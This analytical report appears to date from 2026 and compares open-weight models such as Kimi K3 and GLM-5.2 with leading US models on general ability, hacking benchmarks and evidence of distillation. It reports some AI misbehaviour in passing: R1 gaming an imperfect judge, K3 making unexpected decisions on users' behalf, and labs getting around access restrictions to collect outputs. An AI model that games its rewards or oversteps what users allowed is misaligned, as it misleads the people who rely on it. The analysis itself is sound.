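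To get the best out of GLM-5.2, CAISI used Z.ai's own instructions for the mathematics tests, which raised the scores by 5 to 10%. It also ran the American models with their outer safeguards switched off so that they would refuse fewer tasks. That is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but the American scores, particularly in hacking, may be higher than ordinary customers could get.

### Cyber capability

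*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with older closed models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older, and GLM-5.2 about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI, using different tests, had also put GLM-5.2's cyber ability level with Opus 4.6. Both institutes therefore place GLM-5.2 closer to the leaders in hacking than CAISI placed it overall.

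The followers did worse on long attacks. One exercise, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps but then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the leading models at hacking.

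In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark connects this result with the idea that open models can look strong but generalize less well than closed ones. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he has a stake in the comparison. AISI is more cautious. It treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has few of them and could not tell whether a model stalled for lack of a hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going. It also did little to adapt its setup to the open models, so it thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

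AISI's overall estimate of the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. But the closed models that the followers had matched were from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI warned that its results did not show how soon open models would match them. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed models. The lag may have grown again after April, but the two organizations' tests differ too much to be sure.

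### Why estimates of the lag disagree

The estimates for general ability vary even more:

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Open and closed models on public tests | 4–6 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Open and closed models on private tests | 8–10 months |
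| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese and American models | 8 months |

Other published estimates fall across the same range and beyond it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, based on other people's data. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a much wider range, six to eighteen months, and says the gap has always been that size.

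Much of the disagreement comes from which date the analyst counts from. CAISI counts from the release of GPT-5, the model V4 Pro most resembled in its tests, which came out 260 days before V4 Pro. Epoch AI counts from the most recent date on which the best closed model was still no better than the open one. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 was not clearly surpassed until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, 157 days before V4 Pro. A model exactly as good as GPT-5 and released on the same day as V4 Pro would therefore be more than eight months behind by CAISI's method and about five by Epoch's. CAISI's eight months can still be fairly compared with DeepSeek's two, because CAISI counted both from the release of the model that V4 Pro appeared to match.

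Epoch AI's rule for deciding when two models are level is also generous, which explains why its figure is four months and not six. Epoch recalculates the index from many random samples of its benchmark results and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed one in at least 5% of them.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Epoch makes its comparison for every day in the period and averages the results, so its figure includes the weeks after an open model's release, when the leaders keep improving. Raschka measures most models on the day their weights came out, when the lag is shortest. He puts the lag at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 175 for Ergo, an American open-weight model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026.

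The analysis of 17 benchmarks has the most direct evidence on private tests. It measures the lag at each score threshold, usually in steps of five percentage points. Across about 110 such cases, the lag on the eight private benchmarks was almost twice as long as on the nine public ones. But the two groups also differed in who produced the scores. Developers or outside contributors supplied many of the public scores, while a single evaluator ran most of the private tests. All of the benchmarks that the analysis classed as reasoning were also private, so the effect of subject is hard to separate from that of privacy.

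Epoch AI acknowledges that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Its index relies on public tests, so it may understate the lag. It also leaves out models that leading labs have built but not released. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 before releasing it. Release dates show only when customers could use a model, so the lag between the labs themselves may be longer than the lag between their releases.

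Analysts also disagree about whether the lag is growing. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. Epoch's estimate of the lag also rose, but only from three months to four. The average gap on its index rose from about seven points to eight, with a 90% range of seven to eleven for the later figure, so there may have been little change.

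Cloutier and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they ask a different question. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. The first era took the longest, with Llama 3.1 405B matching GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024. In the second, DeepSeek's updated R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the third, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

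Three cases are little evidence for such a rule, and the last depends on which model starts the era. The paper starts it with Opus 4.5 because experts found that model more reliable, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on the paper's own tests. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, so starting with it would give a drop from 8.5 months to six, a reduction of less than a third.

Even if the halving is real, the followers may be just as far behind the newest models as before, because the leaders released models more often. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the third era, compared with every 120 days in the second. When Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.7.

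### The change of tests in October 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced many of the tests in its Intelligence Index, four days after Moonshot started selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro. The timing made this close to a natural experiment, because the same models appeared on both versions of the index.

K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the old version, second to Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the new version, the first to take most of its weight (60%) from tests with private questions or held-out answers. On the new version, K3.1 Pro trailed first place by 12 points, up from three.

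| Model | Old index | Points behind first | New index | Points behind first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 5 | 57 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 5 | 50 | 8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 3 | 46 | 12 |

No model had improved in those four days, so the change of tests must explain the difference. It is tempting to conclude that K3.1 Pro owed its earlier score to tuning on public benchmarks, but Artificial Analysis changed much more than the share of private tests:

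- It added FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's code, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks.
- It removed GDPval-AA, the test of office work on which earlier Kimi and GLM models had done well, along with a test of scientific programming and another called AA-LCR.
- It replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a cleaner version called HLE-Diamond, and revised a test of factual knowledge.
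- It reduced CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, to the 40 hardest.

The private tests do not account for most of the gap. K3.1 Pro trailed Opus 5.5 by 31 points on HLE-Diamond (10% weight) and by 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science (15% weight). Weighted, these differences account for about seven of the 12 points, and Artificial Analysis does not describe either test as private. The private CritPt subset contributes less than two points. On FrontierCode 2.0, the best open model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, scored 28% to Opus 5.5's 46%. If K3.1 Pro scored no higher than that, the test adds at least about three points.

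Scores were also further apart on the new tests. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest reasoning effort grew from ten points on the old index to 20 on the new one. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it grew from 20 points to 29. Contamination cannot explain these wider gaps, because each compares a model with itself. If the gap between Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro had widened in the same proportion, it would have grown from three points to between four and six.

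That leaves roughly half of the 12 points unexplained. Private tests and the greater emphasis on scientific research, at which K3.1 Pro was weak, may each account for some of it. The change in tests also moved GPT-6 Astra four points closer to the leader and Gemini 4 Argon three points further away, so shifts of several points can occur without any difference in openness. K3.1 Pro's loss of nine points was more than twice as large as either shift, which is some evidence of a weakness that the old tests did not detect. A better experiment would give every model public and private versions of the same test.

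K3.1 Pro did lead the new index's command-line test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%, but the lead was narrow enough to depend on the source of the scores. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, puts it just behind Opus 5.5, by 65.7 to 66.4. Another follower, Meta, led the document test GDP.pdf with Muse Wonder Full. Followers held first place on two of the nine tests, while Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places overall.

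The 12-point figure also included open models whose weights nobody could yet download. The best models with published weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 32 on the new index, 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. The corresponding gap on the old index was 12 points, according to 佘. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, it therefore brought open models much closer to the leaders on both versions of the index.

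In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Intelligence Index. The leaders had improved so quickly that K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind, by Raschka's count on a separate index.

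## Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It challenged the leading models on a wider range of tests than any other follower's model of the period. Within a week it ranked first for building web pages in Arena's user votes, second in a private test of office work and third on the Artificial Analysis index. Earlier followers had usually done well on only one kind of test. But K3 was far behind the leading models in research-level mathematics and hacking. On both the Artificial Analysis index and the ECI, it was about level with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier and had since surpassed.

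Moonshot itself claimed little more than this. Its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), concedes that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", naming Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old, and GPT-5.6 Sol, then seven days old. It also admits a noticeable gap in user experience. For example, K3 might make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf, and its answers could become unstable if a user switched to it partway through a session with another model.

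### Size, design and price

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro and one trillion for Moonshot's K2 models. It is a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into small networks, the experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* therefore estimated that about 50 billion parameters were active for each token:

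2.8 trillion × 16 / 896 = 50 billion

Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters per token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. The early estimate was too low because it left out the parts that process every token, such as the attention layers and two shared experts. K3 therefore needs roughly twice as much computation per token as people first assumed, and about three times as much as K2 Thinking.

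A model uses attention to relate each token to earlier ones. An ordinary attention layer stores data about every earlier token, so long texts take up a lot of memory. In 69 of K3's 93 layers, Moonshot replaced ordinary attention with Kimi Delta Attention, which uses less memory. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) repeats Moonshot's figure that the design cuts the stored data by up to 75%, close to the share of layers changed. The memory savings make it practical for K3 to take in a million tokens at once. Moonshot also says that its changes to design, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2.

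K3's improvement probably came more from size than from efficiency. thezvi attributes many of the gains to size and expects Moonshot will be unable to repeat such an increase soon. Anthropic has not published the size of Opus 4.8, but scaling01 guesses from a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor that it may have only about 1.5 trillion parameters. If so, Moonshot needed a model almost twice as large to match it.

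Moonshot sold access to K3 from the first day and promised the weights by 27 July. Cross reports that Moonshot released them on that date. Few people could run the model themselves, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerator chips. In the first days, Moonshot's servers were so busy that it stopped accepting new subscribers, and many early opinions of K3 came from people who had hardly used it.

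K3 was also expensive for a Chinese model. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, based on The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.95 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10 | 50 |

K3 was only about 10% cheaper to run than GPT-5.6 Sol, although its token prices were 40 to 50% lower. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its index, it spent an average of $0.94 per task on K3 and $1.04 on GPT-5.6 Sol, so K3 must have used at least 50% more tokens. The saving compared with Opus 4.8, which cost $1.80 per task, was much larger.

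### Results from outside testers

K3's clearest lead was in front-end coding, which means building the part of a website or app that people see. In Arena's ranking for this work, K3 scored 1679 points, Fable 5 scored 1631 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1618, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. By Arena's formula, voters should prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 57% of the time and to GPT-5.6 Sol's about 59%. K3 was the first Chinese model to lead this ranking. Its 48-point lead over Fable 5 was more than twice the 17 points by which Grok 3 took first place in text in 2025.

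However, the votes covered one kind of programming, in which appearance matters a lot. K3 entered Arena's text ranking in ninth place, tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of the standard version of Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

Artificial Analysis tested a wider range of work. Higher numbers are better in every row of the table, but only the first row is a score out of 100.

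| Test | K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 57 | 60 | 59 | 56 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 | 1600 |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 1543 | 1574 | 1501 | 1347 |

K3 scored six points higher on the index than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then. It also ranked first on the company's version of AutomationBench, in which a model carries out tasks across several business applications.

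AA-Briefcase is the most impressive of these results because its tasks are private, and followers did worse on private tests for most of 2026. Each task gives the model a large collection of files and asks for something like a spreadsheet, a presentation or a design mock-up. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) places K3 second to Fable 5, whose work judges would be expected to prefer only about 54% of the time. K3 met 51% of the detailed grading criteria, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its analysis was as good as Fable 5's, but its presentation was weaker than that of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8.

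K3 was also slow, taking an average of 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. It needed 83 rounds of work, compared with 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite its low list prices, K3 cost $10.57 per task, more than Opus 4.8.

On a test of factual knowledge, K3 answered 46% of questions correctly, up from 33% for K2.6. Its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%, which several reports presented as a step backward. But this rate covers only the questions that a model does not get right, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. Multiplying it out gives the share of all questions that each model answered wrongly:

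K2.6: 67% × 0.39 = 26%

K3: 54% × 0.51 = 28%

K3 knew more than K2.6 and gave only slightly more wrong answers, though it was less willing to admit ignorance.

### Moonshot's 35 benchmarks

Moonshot published 35 results of its own for K3. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. It ranked first outright on seven, mostly by small margins.

| Test | K3 | Best rival | Margin |
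|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon (long software projects) | 42.0 | Opus 4.8, 40.0 | 2.0 |
| OmniDocBench (reading documents) | 91.1 | Fable 5, 89.8 | 1.3 |
| AutomationBench | 30.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 29.7 | 1.1 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 91.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.4 | 0.8 |
| DeepSearchQA (web research) | 95.0 | Fable 5, 94.2 | 0.8 |
| ProgramBench (programming) | 77.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 77.6 | 0.2 |
| SpreadsheetBench 2 | 34.8 | Fable 5, 34.7 | 0.1 |

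Some of these rankings depended on the settings. K3's BrowseComp score came from a run where it condensed its earlier work once its context reached 300,000 tokens. Without that step, it scored 90.4%, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. On DeepSearchQA, Moonshot had no score for GPT-5.6 Sol.

On the tests that Moonshot scored out of 100, K3's wins over Fable 5 were also narrower than its losses. The 12 wins were by an average of 1.8 points, and the 20 losses by an average of 4.2. The largest loss was on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, where Fable 5 scored 53.3% and K3 scored 43.5%.

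K3's largest win over Fable 5 was on SWE-Marathon, where it scored seven points higher. On 35% of the tasks, Anthropic's safety filters stopped a request to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answered instead. Customers faced the same filters, so the comparison was fair for someone choosing a model to use, but it was weaker evidence of which company had trained the more capable model.

Moonshot also tested the models in different harnesses. It ran K3 mostly in its own Kimi Code, the Claude models mostly in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, and took many other scores from public leaderboards. Using Kimi Code seems to have helped K3 very little. On DeepSWE, a software test, K3 scored 67.5% in Kimi Code and 67.3% in the simple harness that the official leaderboard uses. On one of Moonshot's internal tests, it did slightly better in Claude Code than in Kimi Code. Moonshot's testing does not seem to have put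 rival models at a disadvantage either. Fable 5 had scored 30.7% on PostTrainBench in the June comparison that GLM-5.2 led, but it scored 41.4% in Moonshot's own runs, ahead of K3's 36.6%.

All of K3's scores came from its maximum reasoning effort, the only setting available at launch. Moonshot's table also lists Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 at their maximum settings, so critics who discounted K3's scores for this reason had a weak case that the comparison was unfair. A better objection, made by thezvi, is that K3 typically used far more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on similar tests. The scores reflect the best K3 could do, and a customer who wanted quick or cheap answers would have got worse results.

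Moonshot's choice of tests is harder to defend. It included no test of long documents, and scaling01 noticed that it also left out hacking, biology and serious mathematics. The model card, with results up to 23 July, filled some of the gaps. K3 came first on a test of long documents, with 74.7%, but scored only 23.4% on the physics problems of CritPt, compared with 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On law, it led one test and came third on another. In the model card's longer table, K3 beat Fable 5, its strongest rival, in 16 of 46 comparisons. This was almost the same proportion as before, so the original choice of tests had not greatly favoured K3 over Fable 5.

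The card also revised some of the original scores. K3 rose from 73.2% to 76.5% on Toolathlon, a test of work with many tools, and from 37.6% to 41.0% on APEX-Agents, a test of professional tasks. Both changes put it ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had trailed. Fable 5 rose from 84.6% to 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which reduced K3's lead over it from 3.7 points to 0.3. These scores changed by more than three points within days, and many of K3's wins and losses were by smaller margins.

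### A composite that may favor K3 over Fable 5

Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August that K3 "may score higher than Fable 5" on their composite for agentic models. A higher score would be the best evidence that K3 had caught up with the frontier. The composite is the average of four tests, each scaled so that the best model gets 100. The tests are Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSWE, BrowseComp-Plus (a variant of BrowseComp), and τ³-Banking, in which the model acts as a bank's customer service agent.

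The scores in Moonshot's model card give an idea of where such a lead could come from, with ordinary BrowseComp in place of BrowseComp-Plus.

| Test | K3 | Fable 5 | K3, scaled | Fable 5, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 88.0% | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSWE | 67.5% | 70.0% | 92 | 96 |
| BrowseComp | 91.2% | 88.0% | 100 | 96 |
| τ³-Banking | 33.4% | 26.8% | 100 | 80 |
| Average | | | 98 | 93 |

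On these figures, K3 leads by five points, almost entirely because of the banking test. Without it, both models average 97. The gap of 6.6 percentage points on that test has a large effect because every model scored low, and scaling the best score to 100 magnifies the differences between low scores. Artificial Analysis, which supplied the banking scores, revised the test in early August.

The staff of SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Cloutier and colleagues work, still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. One reason they gave was that Anthropic had built better products around its model. The other, which concerns the model itself, was that benchmarks are an imperfect substitute for real work.

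### Mathematics and cyber tests

K3 did worst on the hardest problems. It solved about 39% of Tier 4, the most difficult level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test of advanced mathematics, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved nearly 90%. According to scaling01, K3 was even behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. On GPQA Diamond, which had become too easy to separate the best models, K3 scored 93.5% and Fable 5 92.6%.

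AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3's hacking ability and published the results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, is a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model can get in exploiting a known software flaw. The second was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had already given to GLM-5.2.

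| Measure | GLM-5.2 | K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Tasks with the most severe outcome | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but closer to it than to the leaders. It failed to achieve the most severe outcome on any of the 41 tasks, which is unlikely to be bad luck, since a model that could achieve it on even 10% of such tasks would fail all 41 only about once in 75 tries. K3's one complete network attack is also significant because only four closed models had managed it before. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the attack would be harder on a well-protected one.

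The institutes call these results preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They also switched off the outer safeguards of the American models again, so the gap might be smaller for customers, who use those models with the safeguards on. The gap cannot be the result of using a private benchmark, because ExploitBench is public.

K3 did better in a second outside test. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every model the security company had evaluated by the end of 2025 scored zero on its set of long hacking scenarios. Closed models solved their first ones in early 2026, and K3 had now done so too. That would put K3 around half a year behind those models in reaching a first success, though it was not necessarily as reliable.

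Kimi K3 is much weaker at hacking than at programming, which is odd because it programs so well and the two draw on many of the same skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects the weakness to suspicions that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, from which Anthropic's filters would have removed most advanced hacking. This would not explain K3's weakness in mathematics, since Anthropic has no reason to filter it.

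### Six weeks behind or five months

scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Each range counts from the leading models just above and just below K3. At the time, the ECI score was scaling01's own preliminary estimate of 155.5. Epoch AI has since published an official one, based on data from 1 September, of 157.3. K3 still falls between the same two models, so the lag is unchanged.

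| | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 16 July | 57 | 157.3 |
| Leading model just below | Opus 4.8, 56 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 |
| Released | 28 May | 5 February |
| Leading model just above | Fable 5, 60 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 |
| Released | 9 June | 5 March |
| K3's lag | 37–49 days | 133–161 days |

K3 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on both indices, scoring 0.4 points below Opus's 157.7 on the ECI and one point above Opus on the Artificial Analysis index. Opus 4.8 had been the best model on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out at the end of May, so K3 was seven weeks behind by that measure. It was further behind on the ECI, where GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed K3's level in March.

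GPT-5.4 Pro is a version of GPT-5.4 that uses more computation on each question. If OpenAI's Pro models are excluded, the first model to exceed K3 on the ECI was the standard GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and the range becomes 84 to 133 days, or 2.8 to 4.4 months. The Pro models were available to the public and belong to the frontier, but many customers would not have paid for them, so whether to count them depends on the purpose of the comparison.

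The rest of the difference comes mainly from the choice of tests. Agentic tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01's count, and K3 was strong at both. The ECI also includes FrontierMath, where K3 was weak.

Small changes in score can also change the lag a lot. If K3 had scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index instead of 57, it would have matched GPT-5.5 from April, and its lag would have been 84 days instead of 37. The lag on the ECI is similarly sensitive. Epoch's 90% range for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom of that range, GPT-5.2 Pro would already have been ahead of K3 in December 2025, making the lag seven months. At the top, the lag would be less than three months. Both figures ignore the uncertainty in the other models' scores.

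Epoch's trend line for the leading models passed K3's score around 10 February, five months before K3 came out. scaling01 also fitted lines to the Chinese models and measured a gap between the two countries' trends of 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on the ECI. The longer figure is the better guide to general capability, but someone choosing a model for office work or web design had good reason to prefer the shorter one.

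K3 scored higher than some American companies' best models on both indexes. On the ECI, it beat every model that Google, Meta or xAI had released by then, the best of which was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 154.6. In July 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had public models that were clearly better than K3.

### "Gone" or on the trend line

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." It cited Arena's rankings, where K3 was first in front-end coding and ahead of Opus 4.8 in text, and K3's price, which was 40% below that of Opus 4.8. Much of the argument was commercial. Axios reasoned that K3 could threaten the prices and valuations of American labs without being the best model in the world, because a company might prefer a model that was nearly as good, cost less and could run on its own machines. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic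 had newer systems on the way, but thought that China had shown it could close such gaps quickly.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he believed K3 had overturned the common view that China lagged by six to eight months. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts now described the lag in "weeks".

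Moonshot said that K3 performed competitively with Fable 5 and substantially outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on one test, in which each model had up to 24 hours to speed up four low-level programs for graphics chips. It also said that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than K3 overall. In an influential misreading, Gordon (2026), in the Fortune article *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported the test result as Moonshot's account of K3's general performance. Gordon also reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027. K3's release was consistent with that forecast, because K3 was less powerful than Fable 5.

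Investors reacted less strongly than they had to R1. Google's shares fell 4.4% on the day and Nvidia's fell a little over 2%, compared with Nvidia's 17% fall in January 2025.

thezvi called K3 "a very good model with excellent benchmarks" and still put it at least four months behind, with six as his best guess. He pointed out that the preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the trend of earlier Chinese models. On this view, a follower that releases a model every few months will look as if it has caught up each time, and then fall back until its next release. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, likewise thought K3 very good but "roughly where I would expect on the curve rather than an unexpected leap". He complained that people were drawing conclusions from votes and nearly saturated benchmarks instead of testing K3 on very hard problems.

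By the Artificial Analysis index, Axios was right that K3 had caught up with a model that was at the frontier weeks before. But matching a rival's previous model still leaves a short lag, so America's lead was not gone. The results in mathematics and hacking, most of which came out after the first headlines, support thezvi and Mollick. The trend-line argument needs some qualification, because K3 was a somewhat larger step than the trend required. Epoch's final score for K3 is 3.8 points higher than its score for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, the best Chinese model until then, which was only two months older. The leaders usually take about three months to gain that much, though one model is too little to establish a new trend.

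People who tried to judge K3 without benchmarks also placed it several months behind the frontier. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, looked at how well K3 did mathematics without writing out its reasoning, as a test of its initial training, and estimated that it was about eight months behind. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had joined OpenAI, found K3 about as good at agentic coding as the best public models of early 2026. Although OpenAI was one of K3's main competitors, he did not think copying American models could explain away its performance.

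## What the leads owed to imitation

Ball thought copying could not explain away Kimi K3, but on 22 July 2026, six days after K3's release, the White House's science adviser accused Moonshot of having used Claude Fable 5 to develop it. American companies and officials had been making similar charges against Chinese labs since R1. By July 2026 there was good evidence that several of these labs had collected outputs from American models in bulk, but much less evidence of how much this had improved their own models.

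### Four ways to gain on a leader

A follower can distill a leader's model by training on its answers or by using it to judge attempts by the follower's own model. A follower can also copy the leader's methods without using the leader's model, or rely on its own inventions and more computing power. Most followers probably do several of these at once.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how a lab can use a stronger model to train its own. The stronger model can write practice problems with solutions, or spell out its reasoning, for the lab to use as training data. It can also remove errors and duplicates from the lab's existing data and grade answers during reinforcement learning.

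Grading becomes more valuable as tasks get harder to check. A short program can check a sum, but only a very capable model can judge whether a large piece of software still does everything it should after being rewritten in another language. When DeepSeek trained R1 with an imperfect judge, the model learned to raise its scores without getting better. A good judge may also take a follower further than good answers can. A model trained on a leader's answers mostly learns to give similar ones, while a model rewarded for its best attempts can find solutions the leader would not have written.

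Each source of gain leaves different evidence:

| Source of gain | Evidence for it | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a leader's answers | Bulk requests in the leader's records; the same habits and mistakes in both models | The follower picked up AI-written text from the web |
| Using a leader's model as judge | Bulk grading requests in the leader's records | Ordinary customers also have models grade work |
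| Fast following | The follower adopts a method soon after a leader reveals it | Both labs had the same idea |
| Own inventions or scale | Designs that other labs can test; more chips | The gain came from better data |

The best test would be to train the same model twice, once with the leader's outputs and once without. Outsiders cannot do this, according to CNAS, because they lack the lab's starting model, its private data and the collected outputs, and because the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

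A model's pattern of strengths is poor evidence of imitation too. Chinese models come closer to the leaders on software repair than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. This could be because software skills are easier to extract from a rival's model or, as CNAS points out, because the labs put their limited resources into work that customers pay for.

### Traces in a model's answers

The most obvious sign of imitation is a model that identifies itself as another model. thezvi reports that one user found K3 called itself Claude about one time in ten. This suggests that K3's training data contained text from Claude, though Moonshot may not have included it on purpose. Similarly, in December 2023, xAI's Grok model cited OpenAI's policies when refusing a request. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's answers and that xAI had accidentally picked some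 up.

Other resemblances between K3 and Claude are harder to explain as accidents. Users noticed that K3's written reasoning follows the same pattern as Claude's, for instance by ending with decisions about formatting. People probably post a model's reasoning online far less often than its answers, so K3 is less likely to have picked up this pattern by accident. The researcher Jan Betley found that K3's answers, like Claude's, describe a collapse of the AI boom as less likely when the question is about investing in Anthropic, even though Moonshot had no reason to want its model to favor a competitor.

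A watermark could provide stronger evidence. This is a hidden statistical pattern that a company builds into its model's choice of words, and some watermarks carry over into other models trained on the text. Suppose that a secret key marks half of the possible words at each point, and that the watermarked model prefers the marked ones. In ordinary text, about 50% of the words would be marked. If a suspect model writes 100,000 words and 51% are marked, the excess, measured in standard deviations, is:

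z = (0.51 − 0.50) / √(0.25 / 100,000) = 6.3

If each word is an independent trial, such an excess would occur by chance less than once in a billion tests. With enough text, the test can therefore detect even a faint trace. But it cannot show how much the suspect model gained, or whether its maker collected the text deliberately. It would also miss cases where a follower used a leader's model as a judge, because the follower then trains on its own model's answers.

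### R1

OpenAI said in late January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" for this, according to the website China-US Focus. A year later, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected outputs, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

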